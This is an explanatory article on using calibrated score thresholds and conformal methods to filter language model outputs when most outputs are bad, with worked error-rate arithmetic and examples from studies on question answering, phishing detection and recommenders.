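# Filtering model outputs with a calibrated score threshold when most outputs are bad

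## Scores, thresholds and the error rates of a filter

A threshold filter decides which outputs of a machine-learning model reach a user. A scoring procedure gives each output a number, and the filter releases the outputs that score at or above a cut-off and withholds the rest. The idea dates back to at least 1970, when researchers were studying classifiers with a "reject option", which may decline to classify a doubtful case. The machine-learning literature now calls this selective prediction. It has a new use in large language models, which write fluent text that is sometimes false. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that companies often run these models at a scale where people cannot review every output.

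An operator can set the score threshold by judgment or with a conformal method. Conformal methods, a family of statistical procedures that goes back to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps a specified error rate below a level the user sets. They do not assume a particular shape for the data's distribution. How useful this guarantee is depends on which error rate it covers and on how many of the model's outputs are bad before filtering.

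Consider a service that answers factual questions. A language model writes an answer, a second program (the checker) gives it a score between 0 and 1, and the service shows the answer if the score is at least λ. Otherwise the user sees a note that no reliable answer is available. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be good. (Several papers score the other way round: Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, use an uncertainty score and accept an answer when it falls at or below the cut-off. Flipping the sign turns one convention into the other.)

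### What counts as bad

"Bad" means whatever the operator wants to keep from users. In the question service, it means a wrong answer. For a program that summarises medical records, it could mean a statement that the record does not support, and for a public chatbot, a harmful instruction. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) lets the application choose the criterion, which compares the output with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. The mathematics uses only that result.

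A person or program still has to apply the criterion, and grading mistakes carry over into every later number. Exact match, a common automatic test, accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) argues that this test suits generated text badly because many different sentences can answer the same question correctly. The paper reports that filters fitted with exact match were far too conservative.

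Bad rates vary widely between tasks. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured them for five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found averages from 3% (extracting fields into a structured record) to 80% (NQ Open, a set of short factual questions). A service where 80% of answers are bad is therefore realistic. But Kotte graded NQ Open by exact match, so some of that 80% may be right answers in other words. The models are also small by 2026 standards, and larger ones can do better. On a task of marking names in news text, the average loss was 42% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 24% for one with 72 billion.

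### Where the scores and labels come from

A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each. Scoring an output from these probabilities takes the least computation. Multiplying them gives longer outputs lower scores. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. The geometric mean is 0.9 in both cases, which is why Bouchard and Chauhan consider it among the easier token scores to interpret. Many commercial interfaces do not provide token probabilities.

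A score based on agreement among samples can be computed from the text alone. The service asks the same question again, say ten times with some randomness, and the score is the share of new answers that match the original, so seven matches give 0.7. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as agreeing, and then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale it so that the score is 1 when all answers share one meaning and 0 when every answer has a different meaning.

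A judge model can also read the question and answer and grade them. In one scheme it picks "incorrect", "uncertain" or "correct", which become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the operator has very few places to put a cut-off. Finally, a trained classifier can learn from graded outputs which features go with good answers. Kotte fed several scores into a logistic regression. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, the token and agreement scores consistently beat the judges, but the ranking of individual scores changed from dataset to dataset. The judges they tested were also models from early 2025 or before.

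Fitting a cut-off requires a calibration set of outputs from the same model, each with a score and a good-or-bad label, that were not used to train the model or the scorer. A scorer usually separates good from bad better on the outputs it was trained on than on new ones, so a cut-off fitted on its training outputs would tend to be too low. The usual remedy is to split the data at random into a training part and a calibration part, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes.

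### Four error rates on 1,000 outputs

Suppose the service produces 1,000 answers, of which 800 are bad, and the cut-off lets through 5% of the bad answers and 90% of the good ones. The table shows how many good and bad answers pass the filter in this case, and how many pass the same filter when only 200 answers are bad.

| Quantity | Definition | 800 of 1,000 bad | 200 of 1,000 bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
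| Bad-output pass rate | bad released ÷ all bad | 40/800 = 5% | 10/200 = 5% |
| Good-output loss rate | good withheld ÷ all good | 20/200 = 10% | 80/800 = 10% |
| Joint error rate | bad released ÷ all outputs | 40/1,000 = 4% | 10/1,000 = 1% |
| Released error rate | bad released ÷ all released | 40/220 = 18.2% | 10/730 = 1.4% |
| Release rate | released ÷ all outputs | 220/1,000 = 22% | 730/1,000 = 73% |

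A user who reads a released answer faces the released error rate, while an operator who counts bad released answers per thousand requests measures the joint error rate. The joint error rate equals the released error rate times the release rate, so it can never exceed the released error rate. In the 800-bad column it is 18.2% × 22% = 4%. That filter would meet a guarantee of a joint error rate below 5%, although almost one in five of the answers it releases is bad. Withholding more answers can lower the joint error rate even when the released ones get no better.

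The literature uses inconsistent names for these quantities. Wang and colleagues call the released error rate the "selection-conditioned error rate", others call it "selective risk", and *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* calls it the "false discovery rate". In *LEC* (2025), which fits thresholds for this rate, "FDR" on the plots means the observed share of errors among accepted answers in a test set, while the theorems concern the underlying expected rate.

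### How the bad rate enters

Write π for the bad rate, b for the bad-output pass rate and g for the share of good outputs that pass (one minus the good-output loss rate). Out of N outputs, πN are bad and the filter releases bπN of them; (1 − π)N are good and it releases g(1 − π)N. Dividing the released bad outputs by all released outputs cancels N:

released error rate = πb / (πb + (1 − π)g)

This is Bayes' rule, and it is easier to use as odds. The ratio of bad to good among released outputs is

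(π / (1 − π)) × (b / g)

so the filter multiplies the incoming odds by b/g, here 0.05/0.9 = 1/18. Incoming odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 18, or 18.2%. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 72, or 1.4%. If 95% of the answers were bad, the odds would go from 19 to 1 down to 19 to 18, and a filter that stops nineteen bad answers in twenty would still release more bad answers than good ones.

The formula can also be used to find the b/g needed for a target error rate. For a released error rate of 5% when 80% of answers are bad, b/g must be at most 1/76. If the filter still passes 90% of the good answers, it can pass only nine of the 800 bad ones, compared with the 40 it passes now. Raising the cut-off lowers b, but it also lowers g. When the bad rate exceeds the target, any filter that meets the target must withhold some minimum share of all outputs, however good its score is.

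Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, did the same calculation over a wider range. They fixed a classifier that catches 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones, then made positives rarer. If "positive" means a good output, their figures give a released error rate of 11.1% when half the outputs are good and 99.2% when one in a thousand is. Their calculation, like the table above, holds the pass rates fixed. Harder questions may raise the bad rate and also produce more convincing wrong answers. If so, b rises too, and the formula with the old b underestimates the released error rate.

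### Ranking, probability calibration and threshold validity

People use "well calibrated" to describe several different properties of a score, and a filter can have one without the others.

Ranking is about order only. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one good output and one bad output at random; AUROC is the probability that the good one scores higher, with ties counting one half:

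AUROC = P(s_good > s_bad) + ½ P(s_good = s_bad)

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for a random one. Rescaling the scores doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same, and its definition doesn't include the bad rate. Baygin and colleagues cut the share of positives from 50% to 1% while keeping the distribution of scores within each class the same. AUROC stayed at 0.866, but average precision, which summarises the share of positives among the top-ranked items, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

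The running example shows this too. If the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that passes 90% of the good answers and 5% of the bad has an AUROC of about 0.98. Of the answers it releases, 18.2% are bad, even though most people would call a checker with that AUROC excellent. A higher cut-off on the same scores would reduce that share to 5%, but the filter would then lose about 28% of the good answers instead of 10%. The operator cannot work out where that cut-off lies from the AUROC alone.

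A score has probability calibration if 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are good, and likewise at every other value, that is, P(good | s) = s. A common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts outputs into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its observed share of good outputs. A score can have probability calibration and still not be useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) observes that a forecast that gives every case the same base rate is perfectly calibrated and useless for decisions. In the service with 800 bad answers, such a checker would give every answer 0.2.

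Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared scores for small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, about 28% of which the models answered correctly. The confidence that a model stated in words had a lower ECE than agreement among samples, 0.037 against 0.070. But agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy in each score band departs from the overall average. Stated confidence (after adjustment) looked well calibrated because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of ten combinations of model and task it never went above 0.5, so a filter with a cut-off just above 0.5 would have released nothing in those nine.

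Sets of scores can also have the same AUROC but different calibration. Baygin and colleagues rescaled one set of scores in three ways. All three versions had an AUROC of 0.825, but their calibration slopes were 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. A cut-off fixed in advance at 0.9 would release different answers under each version, while a cut-off fitted to the ranks of labelled examples would move with the scale and release the same answers under all three.

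If the scores were perfectly calibrated probabilities, the threshold λ would not need to be fitted. Setting λ = 1 − α, where α is the target level, would keep the released error rate at or below α, because each released answer would have at most an α chance of being bad. Real scores are seldom that well calibrated. Kotte found average confidence between 74% and 97% on tasks where the actual loss ran from 3% to 80%, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that tuning a model on human feedback may make its token probabilities less trustworthy.

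A fitted cut-off has threshold validity for a named error rate if that rate stays at or below α on new outputs. This requires neither good ranking nor probability calibration. Even a checker that produces random numbers can have a valid cut-off, though a useless one, if it withholds every output. Good ranking does not guarantee validity either, as Wang and colleagues state explicitly for uncertainty scores. Kotte found that rule-of-thumb cut-offs missed the user's target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. The operator of any single service could not tell whether it was one of them.

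### Exchangeability

Labelled examples can inform the treatment of new outputs only if the two resemble each other, and exchangeability is the usual way to make that precise. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable variables must share a distribution but need not be independent. In one of the book's examples, two binary variables are 0,0 or 1,1 with probability 1/8 each and 0,1 or 1,0 with probability 3/8 each. They are dependent, because the probability that the second is 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when the first is 0, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

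For the question service, exchangeability means that if the graded answers were shuffled together with the next ungraded one, no one could tell from the scores and true labels which answer was new. The new answer's score is therefore equally likely to take any rank in the combined list (ties aside), which lets conformal methods set a cut-off at a quantile of the calibration scores. Some results for language models need the stronger assumption of independent draws.

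The assumption fails when the bad rate changes. If the operator grades answers in a month when 200 in 1,000 are bad, then runs the filter in a month when 800 in 1,000 are bad, the released error rate rises from 1.4% to 18.2% with the same checker and cut-off. Flores and colleagues use the term label shift for a change in the proportions of the classes that leaves the distribution of cases within each class the same. Label shift does not change the bad-output pass rate, because that rate is calculated only from bad outputs.

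### On average, or with probability 1 − δ

The operator fits the cut-off on a random calibration set, so a different sample of graded answers would have produced a different filter with a different error rate. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. The first holds on average over the draw of both the fitting data and the new case. The second requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the fitting data alone, the resulting rule meets its target. The user chooses the failure probability δ, which Kotte sets at 0.1.

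Suppose many services each draw their own calibration set and aim for a joint error rate of 10%. If half of them end up at 2% and half at 18%, the average is exactly 10%, so a guarantee on the average holds even though half the services exceed their target. A guarantee with δ = 0.1 rules this out, since at most one calibration set in ten, in expectation, may lead to a rate above 10%. It doesn't limit how far above 10% those rates can be.

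For the released error rate, "on average" means averaged over the pooled released answers of all the imagined services, because Wang and colleagues define the rate as expected accepted errors divided by expected acceptances. If one service releases 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad, and another releases 100, 60 of them bad, the pooled error rate is 110 out of 1,100, or 10%, but users of the smaller service see bad answers 60% of the time. Filters that release few answers have little effect on the pooled rate, and filters release few answers when the bad rate is high.

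Existing methods offer both types of guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) contrasts conformal risk control, which bounds an expected loss, with COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds to control the error rate of accepted answers with high probability. Kotte also gives a high-probability guarantee, that the released error rate at the fitted cut-off exceeds α with probability at most δ. Wang and colleagues' procedure also uses a δ, but there the 1 − δ confidence level applies to the draw of the data used to certify a safe starting cut-off. The resulting guarantee still averages over the calibration set used to choose the final cut-off.

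## Setting the threshold from a quantile of calibration scores

Split conformal calibration, named after the split between training and calibration data, sorts labelled examples by score and counts down the list to find a cut-off. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* traces the method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Researchers mostly use it for classification, where it gives each new case a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. (Papers on filters often use "coverage" to mean the release rate.) A filter has only two labels, good and bad, and can release an output when calibration excludes "bad" from the output's label set.

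### A cut-off fitted on bad outputs

Suppose the operator of the question service wants a bad-output pass rate of at most β. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the rule for a spam filter that should rarely mistake real email for spam. For the question service it has four steps:

1. Freeze the scorer and collect n bad answers that played no part in training it.
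2. Score these answers and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Compute k, the whole part of β(n + 1).
4. Put the cut-off at the k-th largest bad score, and release a new answer only if it scores strictly above that.

With 800 bad answers and β = 5%, β(n + 1) is 40.05, so k is 40 and the filter releases answers that score above the 40th-highest-scoring bad answer.

To see why this works, put the n calibration scores and the score of a new bad answer in one list of n + 1, and let each score take a turn as the new one. A score passes its turn if fewer than k of the other scores are equal to it or larger. At most k scores in the list can pass. Take the lowest score that passes: all the other passing scores are at least as large, so there are fewer than k of them. If the bad answers are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places, and therefore

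P(a new bad answer passes) ≤ k / (n + 1) ≤ β.

*Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) gives the same argument in terms of ranks. The argument doesn't depend on the scorer's quality or the shape of the score distribution. It also doesn't use good answers, so the bound still holds under label shift.

The rule needs k to be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/β − 1, which is 9 bad examples for β = 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With 98 examples and β = 1%, k is 0.99 rounded down to 0, and the filter has to withhold everything. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) expresses the same shortage as an infinite threshold. With 99 examples, the threshold is the highest bad score, so one good answer mistakenly graded as bad could make the filter much stricter than necessary.

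The probability in the proof is an average over calibration sets. For a fixed calibration set, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) gives the exact distribution of the coverage when no scores tie. For the filter, this means the true pass rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. More data bring the pass rate closer to the target β but don't make it much less likely to be slightly above β. With 99 bad examples and β = 1%, 37% of calibration sets produce a pass rate above 1%, and 14% produce one above 2%. With 999 bad examples, 46% of calibration sets still produce a pass rate above 1%, but only about 0.5% produce one above 2%.

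An operator who wants the limit to hold with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data can use a lower k. Vovk shows that this works if the chance of at most k − 1 successes in n independent trials, each with success probability β, is no greater than δ. For k = 1, β = 1% and δ = 10%, the condition is 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.1, which requires 230 bad examples instead of 99. He also gives a simpler formula, but with 999 examples it would add 3.4 percentage points to the limit, which is too much for a target as low as 1%.

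### A cut-off fitted on good outputs

The same argument can limit the loss of good answers. Given m good calibration answers and a tolerated loss rate γ, the threshold is the k-th lowest of their scores, where k is γ(m + 1) rounded down. The filter withholds only answers that score below this threshold, so a new good answer is withheld with probability at most γ. With 200 good answers and γ = 10%, k is 20.

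The cut-off fitted on bad answers usually differs from the one fitted on good answers. If the bad-answer cut-off is lower, any cut-off between the two meets both limits. If it is higher, no single cut-off meets both, and the operator has to relax a limit, find a better score or treat the answers in between separately. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, send those answers to a human reviewer. Their system acts on its own only when the calibration data rule out exactly one of the two labels.

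### Why neither rule limits the released error rate

The released error rate depends on the bad rate and on both pass rates, and each rule controls only one of the pass rates. In the service with 800 bad answers in 1,000, a 5% bad-output pass rate releases 40 bad answers. These make up 18.2% of the released answers if 180 good ones also pass, 50% if a weaker checker passes only 40 good ones, and 80% if it passes only 10. The rule fitted on good answers keeps about 180 of the 200 good ones, but it does not limit how many of the 800 bad ones pass.

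Filters with the same guarantee can refuse very different shares of safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested three filters for robot controllers on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. Each filter checks a proposed action and brakes instead if the action looks hazardous. They set a limit of 2% on accepted hazards and fitted each cut-off on 598 hazardous actions, one from each recorded run that contained one. The filters accepted between 1.8% and 2.1% of new hazards, as the theory predicts, but one refused 16% of safe actions while the other two refused 30% and 32%. The difference came from the internal representation of the scene that each filter used.

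The limit also applies to the average across all kinds of bad output, not to each kind separately. The filter that accepted 1.8% of all hazards accepted 15.3% of those due to a movable block, because its representation of the camera image left out the block. A chatbot filter could likewise accept no more than 2% of harmful answers overall but a much larger share of one uncommon type.

The bad rate also determines which examples are hard to collect. A 1% limit on the bad-output pass rate requires 99 bad examples, which the operator can get by grading about 100 answers if 99% of answers are bad. At that bad rate, a 1% limit on the good-output loss rate requires about 9,900 graded answers to find 99 good examples, and even a 5% limit requires about 1,900 to find 19. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples. With so few good examples, an operator can be confident of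 stopping most bad answers but still have little idea how many good ones survive, and the released error rate depends on both. For a task like the field extraction that Kotte measured, with a bad rate of 3%, bad examples are scarce instead, and collecting 99 of them takes about 3,300 graded outputs.

### Pooling good and bad examples

Ordinary split conformal classification fits a single cut-off on all the labelled examples together. It scores each calibration case by how poorly the case fits its true label, for instance one minus the probability that the model gives that label, and uses a quantile of these scores as the cut-off. A new case then gets every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. The coverage guarantee holds for all classes combined, so coverage for a rare class can be much lower than the average.

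Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured the effect in virtual screening, where a model predicts the properties of chemical compounds so that a laboratory has fewer to test. Their main dataset has 2,039 compounds, of which 23% do not cross the blood-brain barrier (the rare class). They trained a random forest on half the data, calibrated it on a quarter and tested it on the rest, over ten random splits. With a coverage target of 90%, overall coverage was 90.2%, but it was 98.1% for the common class and 64.8% for the rare class. In a later comparison of scoring methods with the same setup, rare-class coverage was 64.1%, and class-conditional calibration, which fits a separate quantile for each label, raised it to 90.0%.

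The size of the gap follows from the fact that overall coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each class. If the overall figure is exactly on target, then

shortfall of the rare class = (common share / rare share) × surplus of the common class.

Here the common class is 3.26 times as large as the rare one and has a surplus of 8.1 points, which gives the rare class a shortfall of 26.4 points and a coverage of 63.6%. The paper describes the identity as a way to predict the failure from class proportions, but using it also requires measuring the surplus. Class proportions alone give only a worst case. With a 90% target, the surplus can't exceed 10 points, so the shortfall can't exceed 10 points times the ratio of the common class to the rare one. The rare class had a coverage of 89.4% on a nearly balanced dataset, 38.9% when it made up 16% of the compounds, and 4.2% when it made up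 8%, though the 4.2% comes from test sets with only about 28 rare compounds each.

When 80% of answers are bad, pooled calibration with a 90% coverage target could produce label sets that include the correct label for every bad answer but only half of the good ones. The filter would then lose up to half of the good answers, even though the label sets were wrong for only 10% of all answers.

Other datasets show the same pattern. Singh and colleagues ran 3,150 experiments on 15 datasets with rare classes, including a fraud dataset in which 0.17% of cases are positive. Pooled calibration covered less than 1% of the rare class in the worst case, and separate calibration raised rare-class coverage by 61.7 percentage points on average. The gap is smaller when the classes are closer in size. Vovk set a 5% error limit on a collection of 4,601 emails, and pooled calibration gave average error rates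 of 3.6% for real email and 9.1% for spam. With a separate quantile for each label, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%.

Separate calibration often leaves both labels in the set. In the screening study, it raised the average number of labels per compound from 1.05 to 1.26 on the blood-brain dataset and from 0.99 to 1.75 on the most unbalanced one. At an average of 1.75 labels out of two, the model makes no decision on most compounds. Separate calibration also still requires a minimum number of examples from each class. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) notes that a class with fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration examples ends up in every set.

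### Tied scores in a phishing filter

Language models often give only a few distinct scores, and a cut-off cannot separate outputs with the same score. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a filter that flags unwanted email. They fitted the cut-off on legitimate emails to limit the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate emails that the filter flags. Flagging an email corresponds to releasing an output here, and legitimate emails correspond to bad outputs. Recall, the share of unwanted emails that the filter flags, corresponds to the share of good outputs released.

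Three models scored the emails. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, further on 26,202 emails, and prompted two general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for a probability of phishing. The calibration set had 2,000 legitimate emails. For each new email, the method counts the calibration emails with an equal or higher score, adds one and divides by 2,001. If the result is at most 1%, the email's score is above the 20th-largest legitimate score, as in the four-step rule. The system lets emails with a result above 10% through, sends those between 1% and 10% to an analyst and those between 0.5% and 1% to a specialist, and blocks the rest.

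The researchers compared this with the usual practice of choosing a cut-off on a validation set. The table gives their results at a 1% false-positive target on 7,991 test emails, of which 3,911 were legitimate.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Validation cut-off: false positives | Validation cut-off: recall | Conformal cut-off: false positives | Conformal cut-off: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
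| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal cut-offs met the target, but with GPT-4o the filter missed almost half of the unwanted email. Bista and colleagues say they would reject that scorer for this use. Tied scores can make a cut-off stricter than the target requires. Suppose three legitimate calibration emails score above 0.9 and thirty score exactly 0.9. The 20th-largest score is 0.9, and because the rule flags only higher scores, it flags three emails in 2,000 when the target would allow twenty. The next cut-off down would flag 33, which is too many. For the same reason, GPT-4o's results did not change as the target moved from 0.1% to 1%, but recall rose to 88.7% at a target of 5%. Two standard methods of rescaling the scores made no difference for Claude or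 GPT-4o because they preserve both the order of the scores and the ties.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 4.0% for Claude, because the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails. A likely explanation is that the validation cut-off also flagged emails with scores equal to it, while the conformal rule does not. If so, much of the difference in that row comes from how each method treats ties, and a careful operator could have set the same cut-off by hand. The paper notes that a cut-off chosen with the test labels could match the conformal one exactly.

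Random tie-breaking avoids the waste. When a new email ties with calibration emails, the system draws a random number to decide its place among them. Recall for GPT-4o rose from 56.4% to 80.0%. The false-positive rate was 1.1%, which the paper attributes to chance in a finite test set. But 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random number, and two runs with different random numbers disagreed on 7.0% of emails. This makes it awkward for an analyst to explain why the system flagged one message and passed an identical one.

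The researchers also asked GPT-4o three times, with some randomness in its answers, and averaged the scores. Recall was 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. They credit the finer scale, since averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. That can't be the whole explanation, because a single random answer already gave 33 distinct scores, compared with 10 for the non-random version, yet its recall was only 28.5%. Averaging probably also helped by reducing noise in the scores.

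To test the effect of calibration set size, the researchers drew smaller sets from the 2,000 emails and refitted the BERT filter. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails. They list a standard deviation of zero for the full 2,000 because there is only one such set. The Beta formula gives about 0.2 points for a fresh set of that size.

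The paper also gives an example of the released error rate when one class is very common, using a simulated inbox in which 2% of the emails are unwanted. The BERT scores rank these emails almost perfectly, and the filter flagged only 0.6% of the legitimate emails, about 58 per 10,000 emails received, but 22% of the flagged emails were legitimate. Performance on real mail could be worse, because the test emails came from a few public collections that differ in vocabulary, and BERT may have learned to recognise which collection an email came from.

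### Stated confidence in a recommender

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) used the rule fitted on good outputs, which barely changed the released error rate. He asked four language models to recommend films, toys or local businesses based on a user's past choices, and to state their confidence in each item from 0 to 100. An item was bad if it did not exist in the catalogue. Bad items made up 0.6% to 2.7% of the films, 11.6% to 38.7% of the businesses and 49.3% to 61.0% of the toys.

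For each model and catalogue, Ravikumar used the confidence scores of real items from 100 held-out users to fit a cut-off. He tried tolerated loss rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, for a total of 48 settings. The share of non-existent items among those released fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, with a median fall of 0.02 points, and it rose in 18 settings. Sixteen of the settings used films, where there were hardly any non-existent items to remove, but about half the items in the toy lists were still fictitious after filtering.

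The rule limits the loss of real items, as Ravikumar states, but does not guarantee fewer false ones. Using the wrong guarantee could explain the result, but the same rule with a good score would have removed most of the false items. If half the items are bad and the scores are as informative as those of the question service's checker (an AUROC of 0.98), a filter that keeps 80% of the good items passes about 2% of the bad ones. The error rate among released items then drops from 50% to about 2%.

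The small effect is therefore due to the score. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across all models and catalogues, while the share of items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. Ravikumar thinks the models rated how well an item suited the user, which is weak evidence of whether it exists. For GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the most false toys, the strictest filter reduced the bad share from 61.0% to 59.4%. That multiplies the odds of bad to good by about 0.94, compared with 1/18 for the checker in the question service. Fitting the cut-off on bad items would not have helped much. Limiting the bad-output pass rate to 5% would have withheld about 95% of the bad items and, if the scores separate good from bad no better at higher cut-offs, almost as large a share of the good ones.

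Labelling errors could hide some of the score's value. Another language model labelled whether each item was in the catalogue, and its labels differed from Ravikumar's manual checks for 22% of the toys checked. The figure was only 7.5% for businesses, but the filter did no better there. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than any of the cut-offs. When Ravikumar tied the request more closely to the catalogue, the share of Llama-3.3-70B's recommended businesses that did not exist fell from 12.9% to 1.5%, because the model suggested different businesses.

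## Testing thresholds to bound the error rate among released outputs

To limit the joint or the released error rate, an operator needs a calibration set with good and bad outputs in the same proportions as the outputs to be filtered. With such a set, conformal risk control can bound the joint error rate, and a method called Learn then Test can bound the released error rate.

### Conformal risk control

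Conformal risk control works with any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold rises. For a filter, the loss is 1 when the filter releases a bad output and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can turn a release into a refusal but never the reverse, so the loss cannot increase. The average loss over all outputs is the joint error rate.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use this method to decide when a language model should decline to answer. Let L(λ) be the average loss of the n calibration outputs at cut-off λ. The operator picks the lowest λ for which

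(n × L(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the highest possible loss for the new output. If the operator already knew the new output's label, they could pick the lowest cut-off at which the average loss of all n + 1 outputs was at most α. That cut-off would not depend on the order of the outputs, so by exchangeability the new output's expected loss there would equal the expected average over all n + 1, which is at most α. The actual rule uses the maximum loss for the new output, so its cut-off is at least as high, and a higher cut-off cannot increase the loss. The joint error rate is therefore at most α on average over calibration sets.

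With good-or-bad labels, the cut-off is the k-th highest score among the bad calibration outputs, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, and the filter releases only outputs that score above it. This is the same rule as for the bad-output pass rate, except that n now counts all graded outputs. For the question service, with 1,000 graded answers of which 800 are bad and α = 5%, k is 50. The filter then passes up to about 6.25% of bad answers, which is 5% divided by the bad rate of 80%. If only 30 of the 1,000 answers were bad, there would be no 50th bad score and the filter would release everything. This is correct because the joint error rate cannot exceed the bad rate.

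Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call their application conformal abstention. They sampled several answers to each question from Gemini Pro, prompted the model to judge which answers agreed, and used the number of matches as the score. The filter kept the error rate within its limit on two question sets. It withheld far fewer answers than filters based on text probability on the set with long answers, and about as many on the set with short answers. They call the bounded quantity the hallucination rate, but their theorem uses the joint loss, so the bound covers wrong answers as a share of all questions.

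The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Markov's inequality gives a high-probability bound, but a weak one. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the joint error rate is below 50% with probability at least 90%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues split the calibration data into three parts, fit a cut-off on each and keep the highest, which lowers the limit to 2.72 × 5%, or 13.6%. An ordinary confidence bound, such as Hoeffding's inequality, is tighter. With 1,000 independent outputs, it requires a margin of 3.4 percentage points, so an observed joint error rate of 1.6% is enough to show with 90% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

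### From the joint to the released error rate

Since the joint error rate is the released error rate times the release rate, a joint error rate of at most α implies

released error rate ≤ α / release rate.

If a filter has a joint error rate of 5% and releases 10% of outputs, half of the released outputs are bad. If it releases 5% or less, a 5% limit on the joint error rate allows every released output to be bad.

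In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) had language models solve each problem 16 times, took a vote weighted by the estimated quality of each solution, and used the winner's share of the vote as the score. They fitted the cut-off by conformal risk control on 200 graded problems, with a joint target of 10%. The table shows real results from two of their settings, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. The bad rate is the error rate of the weighted vote when the filter withholds nothing.

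| Problems and model | Joint target | Bad rate | Joint error rate | Release rate | Released error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School arithmetic, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 10% | 12.6% | 9.4% | 95% | 9.9% |
| Hard competition problems, 8-billion-parameter model | 10% | 46.6% | 9.4% | 55% | 16.8% |
| Hard competition problems, 8-billion-parameter model | 5% | 46.6% | 4.6% | 45% | 9.8% |

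The joint error rate was the same on both sets of problems at the 10% target, but a far larger share of the answers shown to users of the competition filter would have been wrong. Getting the released error rate on the competition problems below 10% required lowering the joint target to 5%.

An operator could try to set the joint target by multiplying the desired released error rate by the release rate. A released error rate of 5% at a release rate of 10% gives a joint target of 0.5%. But a lower target raises the cut-off and so lowers the release rate, and the target then has to be lowered again. In the question service, with the bell-curve scores assumed earlier, the process settles at a joint error rate of about 0.8% and a release rate of about 15%. Finding that point requires estimating the release rate from data, which adds error. A guarantee for one particular filter therefore needs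 a high-probability upper bound on the joint error rate and a lower bound on the release rate, with δ split between the two bounds.

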